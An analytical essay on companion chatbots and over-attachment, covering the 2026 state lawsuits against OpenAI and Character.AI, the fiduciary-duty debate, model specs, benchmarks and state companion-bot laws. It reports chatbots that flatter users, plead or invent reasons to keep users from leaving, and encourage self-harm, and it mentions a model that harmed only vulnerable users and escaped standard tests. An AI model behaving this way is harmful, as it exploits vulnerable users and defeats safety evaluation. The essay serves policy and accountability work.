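Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) attributes a long list of harms to the pursuit of market dominance and large fortunes "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". Florida alleges that Altman personally chose which features went ahead. At a news conference, the attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings (Fortune, 2026). Shanley's *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman* reports that the state also argues OpenAI built ChatGPT to act as a friend or even a romantic partner to maximise engagement and subscription revenue.

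Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* describes the state's most specific allegation about internal warnings. Florida alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for one week, that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted longer, and that the team in charge of catastrophic risks later admitted the testing had been "squeezed". If this is true, OpenAI knew it was rushing. But that team looks for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, so its admission would not show that anyone knew users would become over-attached.

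Florida also cites a month-long MIT Media Lab trial, which OpenAI's own researchers helped run, as evidence that ChatGPT harms people. Their involvement strengthens the state's case that the company had notice of a problem, although the trial couldn't establish that heavy use caused the harm. It also, awkwardly, gives other developers a reason not to study their users, because Florida would have had less to cite if OpenAI had never studied its own.

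On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI as well. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints share large passages, so they are closer to one account than eight. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. They also allege that whistleblowers and other internal critics had given the company reason to know about the dangers, and that it still hurried from one release to the next with too little testing.

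They also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and build dependency. Sycophancy alone can't prove that purpose, because training on users' approval can make a model sycophantic without anyone intending it. Much stronger evidence would show that managers knew how users' approval was changing the model and chose how much weight to give it in training with that in mind.

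OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve them, according to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). In August, it had introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards around suicide and sexual conversations, and the incidents in the complaints may all predate it. The states answer that the current version isn't clearly less dangerous. In October, Common Sense Media reported that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

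### What Kentucky says Character.AI knew

Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, in January 2026. (Daniel De Freitas is not the Harvard researcher who studied companions' farewells.) Both had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier conversational model that Google decided not to release. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the founders knew why Google had withheld it, left to sell something similar, and put growth ahead of children's safety.

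Kentucky relies partly on Shazeer's public statements. In a 2023 interview, he said that large companies worry about launching products that can say anything. He compared what those companies had to risk with what they had to gain, and said that a startup could move faster. He wanted to "launch as fast as we can".

This is closer to open acceptance than anything in OpenAI's record, because Shazeer described the trade-off himself. It is less clear whether he had over-attachment in mind, since he could instead have meant that a product that can say anything might insult people, give false medical advice or embarrass its owner. Kentucky also points to the public controversy over a Google engineer who came to believe that LaMDA was sentient. That should have warned the founders that people can form strong beliefs about a chatbot, but Kentucky makes the stronger claim that it gave them "actual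 knowledge" of the psychological dangers.

Kentucky blacked out many details of its allegations against Character.AI in January, then filed the full text on 7 October. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes conversations from 2025 in which, the state alleges, characters encouraged users, including children, to harm themselves. In March 2025, one user emailed the company's help centre to report that a character had turned aggressive and suggested suicide.

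If that email is genuine, someone told Character.AI about a dangerous conversation eight months before the company removed open-ended chats for under-18s. The email doesn't show that anyone with the power to change the product read it. It was also about a hostile character. An over-attached user has little reason to write to a help centre, because the companion is doing what the user wants, so a company will learn about cruelty from complaints much sooner than it learns about dependence.

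Character.AI didn't immediately respond to Horwitz about the new details, and the circumstances of the conversations remain unclear. According to LegalReader, when Kentucky first sued, the company told a local newspaper that users' safety was its highest priority and that it had gone further than the law required by removing those chats. Google says it played no part in developing Character.AI's products. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) reports trying the app after the filing and being unable to reproduce the behaviour, though one reporter's attempt can't rule it out.

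Removing the chats was a sacrifice for a company that depended on engagement, but it came after a bereaved mother sued in 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of states has since told the bankruptcy court that Character.AI marketed its app as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". This is also an allegation. Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), a court-record review published on an app maker's website, found that as of 25 October no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

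A verdict against Character.AI might not settle whether anyone there had a blind spot, because the states may be able to win these cases without showing which explanation is right. Kentucky alleges that the company "knew or should have known" of users' vulnerabilities. That wording covers a company that knew about the harm and accepted it, and it may also cover one that discounted warnings or never looked.

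### Which explanation fits

OpenAI didn't know the scale of the harm until the spring of 2025, but that doesn't explain why it hadn't looked. Its staff had argued about dependence on Replika in 2020, and a competitor was testing for sycophancy by 2022. OpenAI had a business reason to track how often users came back, and it did so for two years before its release process included a sycophancy test, which it had only a safety reason to run.

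Every large developer has now been warned. A group of state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Replika and Chai, about sycophantic and delusional outputs and reports of disturbing conversations with children.

Discounting best fits the April release and the lapsed break reminder. Testers whose job was to judge tone noticed the problem before the managers who made the decision accepted it. The company also required stronger evidence for bad results than for good ones. It treated a month-long trial with 981 people as too weak to justify a reminder, but accepted good results from a small A/B test as enough to release a model to everyone.

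Money may still not have been the main cause. Engineers tend to trust numbers over impressions, and a university lab with no revenue might have released HH too. Nobody has reported that managers discussed revenue when they overruled the testers. The commercial interest probably mattered earlier, by helping to determine which numbers the managers saw.

The evidence that companies see the problem and carry on is thinner, but it gets stronger over time. OpenAI knew it was making a trade-off when it went back to GG, though apparently it did so for the sake of the model's ability. By October 2025, it had estimated how many users were unusually attached, believed that its safer model was less appealing, and set a target for more daily users. A manager could honestly believe that safety and growth in daily users were compatible. But it becomes harder to call the choice a blind spot each time a company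 measures a harm and then makes the same choice again.

Internal documents could settle much of this. New York and California are leading a multistate investigation of OpenAI, and New York has subpoenaed records on user engagement and retention, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. The subpoena also covers sycophancy, according to ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. The most useful record would show what the managers who set the 5% target had read beforehand. If they had an estimate of how many more people would become over-attached and approved the target anyway, they accepted the harm. If the safety team sent them the 0.15% figure and they called it too uncertain to act on, they discounted it. If the figure never reached them, they were ignorant of something their own company knew.

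## Does the comparison between a company and a practitioner hold?

The comparison with Helen can't fit a company perfectly, because OpenAI's managers discounted some warnings and apparently accepted some harms. The argument for supervising her had five steps: Helen gains from Maya's dependence, the gain biases her judgement, the bias feels to her like care, Maya is badly placed to object, and so someone else must look at the decision. A company may match only some of these steps.

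Lantern clearly gains from users' dependence, although the amount varies with how it charges. But it would gain just as much from a different subscriber, so its interest in a user is more like Helen's interest in her fee than her fondness for Maya.

### A bias that nobody holds

It is harder to say how the gain biases a company's judgement. Countertransference begins in a practitioner's own feelings, some of them unconscious. A company has no feelings, but its employees do, and motivated blindness can affect each of them as it affects auditors. An organisation can also behave as if it were avoiding something when none of its members has decided to avoid it, as in a case the psychoanalyst Isabel Menzies Lyth described in 1960.

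The matron of a general teaching hospital asked for help assigning student nurses to practical work. The researchers found that the nurses were under great stress and many students were dropping out. *Nurses Under Stress* (Menzies Lyth, 1961) explains that the hospital's routines protected nurses from anxiety by keeping them at a distance from patients. On a typical ward, eight to ten students each did a few tasks for many of the about thirty patients. Nurses tended to refer to patients by bed number or illness. The hospital kept moving students to new wards, so they learned not to get attached, and nurses checked and rechecked even trivial decisions so that nobody had to bear the responsibility alone.

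Nobody had designed these routines as a defence. They spared nurses some distress at the time, but also stopped them from learning to cope with it, so their stress remained high. The hospital was slow to change its methods even when they plainly no longer worked. Smith (2014), in *Work from the 1950s that can help us reform healthcare today*, quotes the original study's finding that changes tended to begin "only at the point of crisis".

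A metric could have a similar effect at Lantern. Staff who discuss version B in terms of its daily return rate don't have to picture someone awake with the app at four in the morning. Developers of small apps sometimes see such people, because they read the chats. Minh Luong told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that what he read on OpenCharacter was "quite disturbing", and that he couldn't imagine doing the work for years. Noé Campo also reads his users' chats and has noticed that some get attached, but he still built the "I miss you" emails.

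The hospital is an imperfect match for a companion app. Its routines kept nurses too distant from patients, whereas the app makes some users too attached. The nurses were anxious because they saw suffering every day, while most engineers at a large developer never meet a user and may have little anxiety to avoid. Companies also have a more mundane reason to count returning users, since return visits are easy to count and help predict revenue.

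Even Elliott Jaques, who published a paper on social systems as a defence against anxiety in 1955, came to put less weight on psychology. He says in Kirsner's *The Intellectual Odyssey of Elliott Jaques* that by 1988 he thought leaders' personalities made no difference unless they were disordered. The part of Menzies Lyth's account about routines carries over best to a company. What an organisation counts and checks can bias its decisions even if nobody in it is biased, so a company can have a blind spot without having an unconscious.

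### People who see the problem

Helen works alone, but a large company employs many people who disagree with one another, and some of them will notice what the others miss, as some did at OpenAI.

Noticing a problem may not change much. In the hospital Menzies Lyth studied, senior nurses firmly taught students not to call patients by their bed numbers, but the students kept doing it because it made the work easier to bear. An individual can also see a problem and have a reason to leave it alone. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app from Romania with his wife, told the Bureau that developers who look only for money "drop all guardrails". He had raised his own app's declared minimum age from 13 to 16, but said stronger age checks would drive users away.

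This objection does show that "blind spot" is a poor name for something that several people at the company can see. The problem in such a company is that the people who see it don't make the decision, or have other reasons to give it little weight. Disagreement is also an advantage a company has over Helen, provided that someone who objects can stop a release.

Companies also differ in whether their staff mistake the bias for care. A product manager can sincerely take returning users as proof that the product helps them, much as Helen took her warmth towards Maya as proof of good therapy. But Campo, who described his own paywall to the Bureau as "very capitalist", isn't mistaking his financial interest for kindness, so a supervisor would have no such mistake to point out to him.

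### Whether an open motive protects users

Maya couldn't have known that Helen was lonely, but everybody knows that companies want money. Some users act on this knowledge. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of chatbots as mental health support, quotes a participant who had learned about manipulative goodbyes and said this "has started to push me away from those platforms". Another participant noticed that every chat ended with a series of questions and compared this to social media.

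But a user can know that a company wants money and still not notice how that motive affects a particular conversation. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), the philosopher Benjamin Lange argues that warning people at sign-up about a chatbot's flattery will fail when it matters, because they forget the warning or assume that the present exchange is an exception. Each reply can look helpful by itself. Maya could have compared Helen's four reasons for delay, but a companion's user would have to compare hundreds of chats to see a pattern.

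Users may also forget that a company is involved. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* argues that people feel they are in a relationship with a chatbot but are really in one with a technology company. Telling them that the chatbot is artificial may not help. Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users* reports that this knowledge can increase trust and self-disclosure, particularly among socially anxious people. This evidence is only indirect, because it doesn't cover telling users how the company earns money.

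Users are worse placed to object than Maya because the company knows so much more than they do. Helen heard about Maya's week for an hour on Thursdays, while a developer can search millions of conversations for patterns that develop over months. Users can't inspect the developer's training data or test results. Lange concludes that a developer that could detect gradual harm but doesn't look for it has already failed its users, whatever it would have found.

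### The missing duty

Helen has a professional duty to act in Maya's interests, but AI companies currently owe their users no such duty. The law professor Daniel Solove draws this contrast in TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*, and *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) also finds that fiduciary duty does not extend to conversational AI. The lack of a duty doesn't make the bias less likely, since an unlicensed counsellor as lonely as Helen would judge Maya's case no better than Helen did. But it does give outsiders less right to demand that a company judge better.

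Jack Balkin, another law professor, argued in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014) that the law could treat companies that hold personal data as "information fiduciaries" that owe their users loyalty and care. He compared them to doctors, lawyers and accountants, who may not use what clients tell them against those clients, because people also have to trust online services with sensitive information. A company's duties would depend on the service it offers and the dependence it encourages, so Google wouldn't have to follow the same rules as a psychotherapist. A later restatement, whose abstract appears in *Fiduciaries* (2020), adds a duty of confidentiality and extends all three duties to anyone who receives the data.

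In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) doubt that treating companies as information fiduciaries could work. Their best-known objection is that directors already owe a fiduciary duty to shareholders. In *Symposium*, their summary of the argument, they write that what is good for Facebook's users will often be bad for its shareholders, since only advertisers pay. They also point out that Facebook offers no professional expertise comparable to a doctor's, and that most of its users don't understand the terms of the relationship. In their view, much of the harm comes from the company's business model and market dominance, and a duty of loyalty could distract lawmakers from changing either.

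Suppose Lantern's board must choose between its two versions, knowing that version B earns more but leaves more users heavily attached. On Khan and Pozen's account, the directors would have conflicting duties, because the shareholders would be owed version B and the users version A. Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that there is no such conflict in Delaware, whose law governs many large US companies. Directors there must pursue profit within the law. If the law forbade Lantern to exploit its users' attachment, no duty to shareholders would require the board to do so, and directors who knowingly broke the rule could be liable even if profits rose. Tuch adds that financial firms have long owed clients similar duties without anyone finding the conflict that Khan and Pozen describe.

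Tuch has the stronger legal argument, but it works best for a clear rule. A general duty of loyalty would leave Lantern's board, whose judgement is in doubt, to decide whether tender goodnights serve users. Helen's duty to end therapy had the same weakness. Khan and Pozen's point about the business model also still holds. Tuch thinks strong self-interest is a reason to impose fiduciary duties, but leaves open how far companies would have to change how they earn money.

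Companion apps fit the comparison with a practitioner better than Facebook did. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that Balkin's proposal never took hold in law because platforms lacked a defined purpose and users didn't really delegate anything to them or trust them as they would an adviser. Companies now market AI systems as therapists and companions, which invites that kind of trust. A duty of loyalty would stop them from exploiting users' emotional reliance, and Marks thinks courts could recognise it without new legislation. Paid subscriptions also weaken Khan and Pozen's point about advertisers, but only partly, because companies still profit from users who are too attached to cancel.

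Lange reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. A developer that builds a companion to seem attentive and constant has in effect promised to act for the user, whatever its terms of service say. It would then breach its duty of loyalty as soon as its interest in engagement shaped its decisions at the user's expense, even if nobody was harmed. Similarly, a trustee who puts trust money into her own venture is in breach even when the venture succeeds. This rule would let regulators act without proving that engagement features cause over-attachment, which researchers haven't been able to show. It would also put some companies that have hurt no one in breach, and a legislature might reasonably find that too strict.

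A duty of loyalty for chatbots is so far mostly a scholarly proposal. North Carolina legislators introduced a bill to create one in 2025, SB 624, but Public Citizen's tracker of state bills, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, lists no action on it since. *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* argues that directors' existing duties already cover how a company uses data, because misuse exposes the company to foreseeable lawsuits. Those duties would protect over-attached users only to the extent that they seem likely to sue, and people who love their companion rarely sue.

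### When competitors take the users

A company that sees the problem clearly may still fear that restraint will only send its users elsewhere. On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). According to the Bureau, teenagers filled Reddit threads with requests for alternatives, and developers of smaller apps went there to recruit them. Dennis Colley, whose app HereHaven launched in January, said of the people leaving Character.AI, "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." He said his core users were aged 16 to 25. Luong got his first 10,000 users largely by commenting on Reddit. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law called the rush "a race to the bottom".

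Nobody knows how many of Character.AI's teenagers moved to such apps. OpenCharacter's 100,000 users equal only 0.5% of Character.AI's monthly users in early 2024, though other users went to larger uncensored platforms. 404 Media's *'Lobotomized': Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes users' anger about ads and usage limits as well as guardrails, so some people probably left because the company was trying to earn more from them.

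A company that shows restraint may lose a lot of revenue or very little. Suppose Lantern withdraws version B, and 20,000 of the 30,000 extra attached users leave for a rival with equally tender goodnights. Lantern has protected 10,000 people and lost $200,000 a month. If all its 20 million users pay, that is 0.1% of its revenue, a loss it could easily bear. The actual loss would be larger, because plainer goodnights would also make other users return a little less often. Character.AI gave up far more by restricting a whole age group, since minors hold about a tenth of its American accounts.

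Helen faces less of this pressure because other psychologists also have a duty to end therapy, so they can't properly compete with her by keeping clients who have recovered. Competition doesn't excuse a company, but it limits how much improving one company's judgement can achieve, because a developer that sees the problem clearly might protect its users and then lose them to careless rivals.

### Two therapists

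Ruth is an invented therapist who works for a public clinic on a fixed salary. The clinic has a long waiting list and would like her to discharge people sooner. But Ruth needs to feel needed, so she keeps grateful clients for months after they have recovered.

Owen has no such need. He likes his clients well enough and forgets about them on the way home. His clinic charges $150 a session, sells sessions in blocks of ten, and tracks each therapist's renewal rate, the share of clients who buy another block. It trains staff with recordings of the therapists whose clients renew most often. Owen has picked up their habit of raising a new subject in the ninth session, and he sincerely believes this is good technique.

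Each therapist gets a supervisor. Ruth's supervisor notices that her grateful clients stay longest, and they talk about why. If Ruth comes to understand her loneliness or finds company elsewhere, she will judge her clients' progress better, and nothing at the clinic will push her to misjudge it again. Owen's supervisor notices the ninth-session habit and tells him to drop it. He does so easily, and his renewal rate falls from 70% to 55%.

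If clients renew with the same probability r each time, they buy an average of 1/(1 − r) blocks. At 70% that is 3.3 blocks, or $5,000 per client, and at 55% it is 2.2 blocks, or about $3,300, so the supervisor has cost the clinic roughly $1,700 per client. At the next monthly review, the clinic sends Owen for more training, which his colleagues have all had too. He learns to end each block with a warm letter about how far the client still has to go. His supervisor has never heard of these letters and may take a while to discover them.

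Supervision did some good in Owen's case, since his clients heard fewer contrived new subjects. But it didn't address the source of the bias, which was outside Owen. To address that, someone would have to examine the renewal rate and how the clinic uses it.

Real therapists can also work for companies with interests of their own. In *Love in the Time of Shareholders* (Essig, deCastro and Frankfeldt, 2026), deCastro describes Tee, an AI companion that the online therapy company Talkspace sells for about $20 a month. Talkspace doesn't share a user's conversations with Tee with the user's therapist, even when the therapist works for Talkspace and the information could matter clinically. The company calls this privacy, while deCastro thinks it undermines therapy to create a new source of profit. Supervising the therapist would not change this policy in either case.

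A companion AI trained on engagement resembles Owen, except that Owen has more protection against his clinic. He studied elsewhere first, could lose his licence, and can resign, whereas a model's manner comes from its training. Lange makes a similar comparison with financial advisers, whose commission is separate from the advice they give. A companion's developer may be optimising the replies themselves for the engagement it profits from. Correcting the replies can improve them, but the developer still has an interest in engagement and makes every later decision under the same conflict of interest.

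How closely a product resembles Owen depends on what its developer measures. Lange sees no conflict of interest in training on signals that track users' real benefit. Training on users' satisfaction is at first a problem of competence, since satisfaction is an imperfect guide to their interests. It becomes disloyal if the developer knowingly leaves this flaw in place because fixing it would reduce engagement. Training on retention is a conflict of interest from the start. Meta's engagement targets for its AI characters put them in Owen's position. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings is more like a clinic's use of satisfaction surveys, which might lead therapists to flatter their clients even if the clinic were a charity.

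Companions can still sound very much like Ruth. "Please don't leave, I need you!" is what she might say if she put her need into words. But a developer could get that line out of a model by rewarding longer chats, just as Owen's clinic got the letters, without anyone in the company needing the user.

### What the comparison explains

The comparison is useful where it predicts more than we could from knowing that companies want money. It predicts that people who gain from good news will ask for less proof of it, as OpenAI's managers did when they trusted a small A/B test over their testers. It also predicts that users will be slow to report over-attachment. These predictions require only a conflict of interest and a person who is badly placed to object. Auditors would illustrate the conflict of interest as well as therapists do, but therapy is a better comparison for users who feel grateful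 for what is harming them.

The need to be needed is only an illustration of the problem. It shows how someone can hold on to another person while meaning well, but companies don't get lonely, and some developers don't even think they mean well. Menzies Lyth's study of nurses shows how a routine can persist despite everyone's objections, but it is much less useful as evidence that product teams are anxious.

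Taken too literally, the comparison would also wrongly suggest that understanding the bias is enough to correct it. Helen might let Maya go once she understood why she was holding on to her, but Lantern's managers could fully understand their bias and still have the same retention target to meet.

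## What does oversight of the model's behaviour catch, and what does it miss?

Owen's supervisor could stop a bad habit but had no control over the renewal rate that produced it. Most oversight of companion AI is similar. Companies, researchers and lawmakers set out how a chatbot should behave, and some of them test whether it does.

### Companies' written rules

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The current version, which OpenAI introduced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values, two of which bear on over-attachment. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

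In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what a person really wants. These two concerns can conflict when a user is becoming dependent. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT about his day every evening and has stopped ringing his brother. On this approach, the model could ask whether he misses those calls, but it shouldn't cut the conversations short for his own good.

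OpenAI's most relevant commitment concerns training. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a section on the company's intention to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI decides which time is beneficial, and outsiders can't see what it optimises for. The description dates from March, but Mowshowitz compared the October version of the Model Spec with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

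Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is more specific about reliance. It says that the company's model, Claude, should not flatter people or foster "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" when this isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

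Asking what a person would endorse on reflection is a good test for over-attachment, but it is hard to apply during a conversation. Maya accepted Helen's reasons for delay each time and would probably have said she endorsed staying. A companion AI's user might also say this on any given night, yet later regret the whole year they spent with it.

Neither document binds its company as a law would. OpenAI calls the Spec a target for its models, usually one they should reach within three months, and acknowledges that its current models don't fully match it. The Spec's rule against sycophancy is a default that users and outside developers have some freedom to change. Anthropic uses its constitution in training and gives it final authority over its other guidance, but warns that Claude may fall short of it. The constitution applies only to general-access models, and a business that builds an app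 on Claude can give the model a persona within Anthropic's usage policies.

A company can also ignore its own rules, as OpenAI did when it released the April 2025 update even though its Spec already had a rule against sycophancy. Publishing the rules still helps because outsiders can then test a model against them. A published promise may also give a state grounds to argue that a company misled consumers.

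### Tests of companionship and manipulation

Developers run some tests themselves. OpenAI tests for "emotional reliance", which is close to over-attachment. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI defines it as signs of unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. The company reported that an October 2025 change to ChatGPT's default model led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. Clinicians reviewed the responses, but OpenAI chose the standards and ran the test. Anthropic has published results on how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm and how far it has reduced sycophancy. A user could still come to confide only in a model that does well on both.

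Researchers outside these companies have built tests that anyone can repeat. *DarkBench* (Kran et al., 2025) uses 660 prompts to draw out six kinds of manipulative behaviour. One of these, user retention, is a chatbot's attempt to foster a sense of friendship with the user. The researchers sent the prompts to 14 models from five companies and had other language models judge the answers. The judges found manipulative behaviour in 48% of cases on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. On the retention prompts, one version of Meta's Llama 3 showed the behaviour 97% of the time.

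*INTIMA*, by Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) of the AI company Hugging Face, focuses more directly on companionship. The researchers drew on psychological theory and user data to list 31 behaviours, and wrote 368 prompts to test for them. They classed each answer as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. All four models they tested, including versions of Google's Gemma and Anthropic's Claude, reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

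These tests show that models differ considerably, so a developer whose model scores badly can't easily claim that the behaviour is unavoidable. But a high score for reinforcing companionship doesn't measure harm, because a kind answer to a recently bereaved person may reinforce companionship, and a colder one might be worse. Developers have since released newer models, so the 2025 scores are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

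The results also depend heavily on what testers count and what kind of user they pretend to be. DarkBench found sycophancy in only 13% of cases, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that leading models affirmed users much more often than people did. Williams and colleagues trained a model that gave harmful advice only to vulnerable users, and standard tests missed this behaviour.

### What the state laws require

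*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that twelve US states had passed by September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to have a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the person to help. Ten of them, all except New York's and Rhode Island's, add protections for minors, which typically cover sexual content, parental controls and attempts to maximise engagement or create dependency. New York passed a second law in October that goes further than most.

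| State | Whom the rules on manipulation or attachment protect | Main rule | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Users the company knows are under 18, and users of chatbots aimed at minors | Reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques | 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon | Users the company knows or has reason to believe are minors | Reasonable measures against rewards meant to maximise use and guilt at goodbyes | 1 January 2027 |
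| New York (October law) | Under-18s, and anyone whose age the company hasn't properly checked | Twelve prohibited features | 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut | Minors | No companion that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions | 2027 |

Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) defines "manipulative engagement techniques" as those that cause a chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user". Its eight examples include prompting the user to return for companionship, praising the user excessively to create attachment, imitating a romantic partner, and presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. Another is simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete an account. Several of the farewells in the audit by De Freitas and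 colleagues fit that description almost exactly.

Oregon's law has a similar rule about goodbyes. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Oregon also restricts systems of rewards or affirmations, on a variable schedule or otherwise, meant to maximise the time a user spends with the chatbot. California's earlier companion law, in force since January 2026, requires reminders to take breaks but has no comparable rules on manipulation, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

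New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the October law on the 28th. It applies to any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, apart from narrow tools such as customer service bots, so it covers ChatGPT as well as companion apps. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve prohibited features:

- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions;
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
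- giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals;
- flattery or sycophancy;
- raising the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what the user wrote;
- using health or other personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session;
- deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature;
- any other feature simulating a relationship, or deceiving minors, that the attorney general adds by regulation;
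- encouraging suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse;
- encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional or adult help;
- putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's own safety guardrails;
- sexually explicit material.

Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the head of Common Sense Media called the New York bill the strongest children's AI safety bill in the country. Levy also quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who said that several of the bill's categories are broad or undefined and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a 15-year-old writes that her dog died yesterday, the chatbot might break the law by asking how she is coping. If she asks which of two essay titles is better, "I prefer the second" could count as a personal opinion.

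Tobey and colleagues explain that Connecticut forbids offering a companion to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A company in Washington can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable measures, even if its chatbot sometimes fails, but in Connecticut it has to consider what the chatbot could do before offering it to minors. Almost any language model can produce almost anything if a user tries hard enough, so much will depend on what courts consider foreseeable. A company that never tested its chatbot might say it foresaw nothing, but that should be a weak excuse, because the harm only has to be reasonably foreseeable.

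Age is another weak point in these laws. On a general app, Washington's protections apply only once the company knows a user is a minor, which gives it a reason not to find out. Colorado and Georgia require reasonable efforts to estimate age, though Georgia does so only where the risk of sexually explicit content justifies it. New York goes further by allowing a company to offer the prohibited features only to people it has determined to be adults by an approved method, and a user's word isn't enough. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, at least one of the methods offered must not rely on government identification.

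Nobody knows yet how well the bans in Washington, Oregon, New York and Connecticut will work, since none of them is in force.

### The case for stopping at behaviour

Someone might reasonably think that these rules, properly enforced, are all the oversight companion AI needs, because a company's retention target harms users only if it changes how the app treats them.

Incentives are also a poor guide to behaviour. In the farewell audit, Chai gave fewer manipulative replies than Replika, even though Chai showed ads and Replika didn't. A regulator that went by business models might have investigated Chai before Replika. A rule about how chatbots respond to farewells would also cover a hobbyist who earns nothing from a clingy chatbot.

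Outsiders can also observe behaviour easily. Even at Chai's rate of 13.5%, an inspector who said goodbye 20 times would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one manipulative reply (1 − 0.865²⁰). The inspector wouldn't need a subpoena or proof of what anyone at the company intended.

A clear ban can also change which behaviour is profitable. A tactic is worth using only while the money it earns from a user exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose that Lantern's companion pleads with a teenager in Oregon not to leave, and she stays subscribed for another month at $10. Oregon lets injured users claim at least $1,000 per violation, so the plea loses money on average if the chance of paying is more than 1%. New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and at that maximum the threshold would fall to 0.04%.

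Lantern's managers could then keep their retention target and still have a good business reason to remove the plea. An engineer who objected to the plea could also cite a legal risk, which managers may take more seriously than a tester's unease.

This argument is strong for behaviour that a rule can describe and an inspector can see. But p could be very small in practice, because attached users rarely complain and a regulator would have to search for violations. Some of what makes people over-attached may also be hard to describe in a rule or to see in a test.

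### A banned tactic gives way to another

In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the promise of "one more thing" kept people longer than guilt did and didn't increase their desire to quit. Washington's examples cover simulated distress and guilt at a goodbye, but not curiosity. If Lantern removes its pleading and runs another A/B test, the "one more thing" reply may well win. The ban would then have led Lantern to a tactic that keeps users longer and annoys them less.

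Lawmakers have anticipated some of this. Washington's eight examples follow the word "including", so a court could treat an unlisted tactic as manipulative if it prolongs an emotional relationship. New York's attorney general can add features by regulation, but Lantern changes its model every two weeks and is unlikely to wait for new regulations. Broad wording avoids the delay but raises Gluck's problem again, because developers can't tell in advance what it forbids.

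A better rule could require that once a user has said goodbye, the companion's next message lets them go, except in emergencies such as talk of suicide. That would cover pleading, appeals to curiosity and any new tactic an A/B test finds, and an inspector could still check it with a script. But Lantern could try to hold users earlier in the conversation, for instance by having the companion start a story ten minutes before the user usually leaves, and a rule against interesting conversation would be absurd. So better rules can make it harder to replace a banned tactic with another, but they can't prevent it while the company is looking for whatever keeps people talking.

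### Attachment that builds over months

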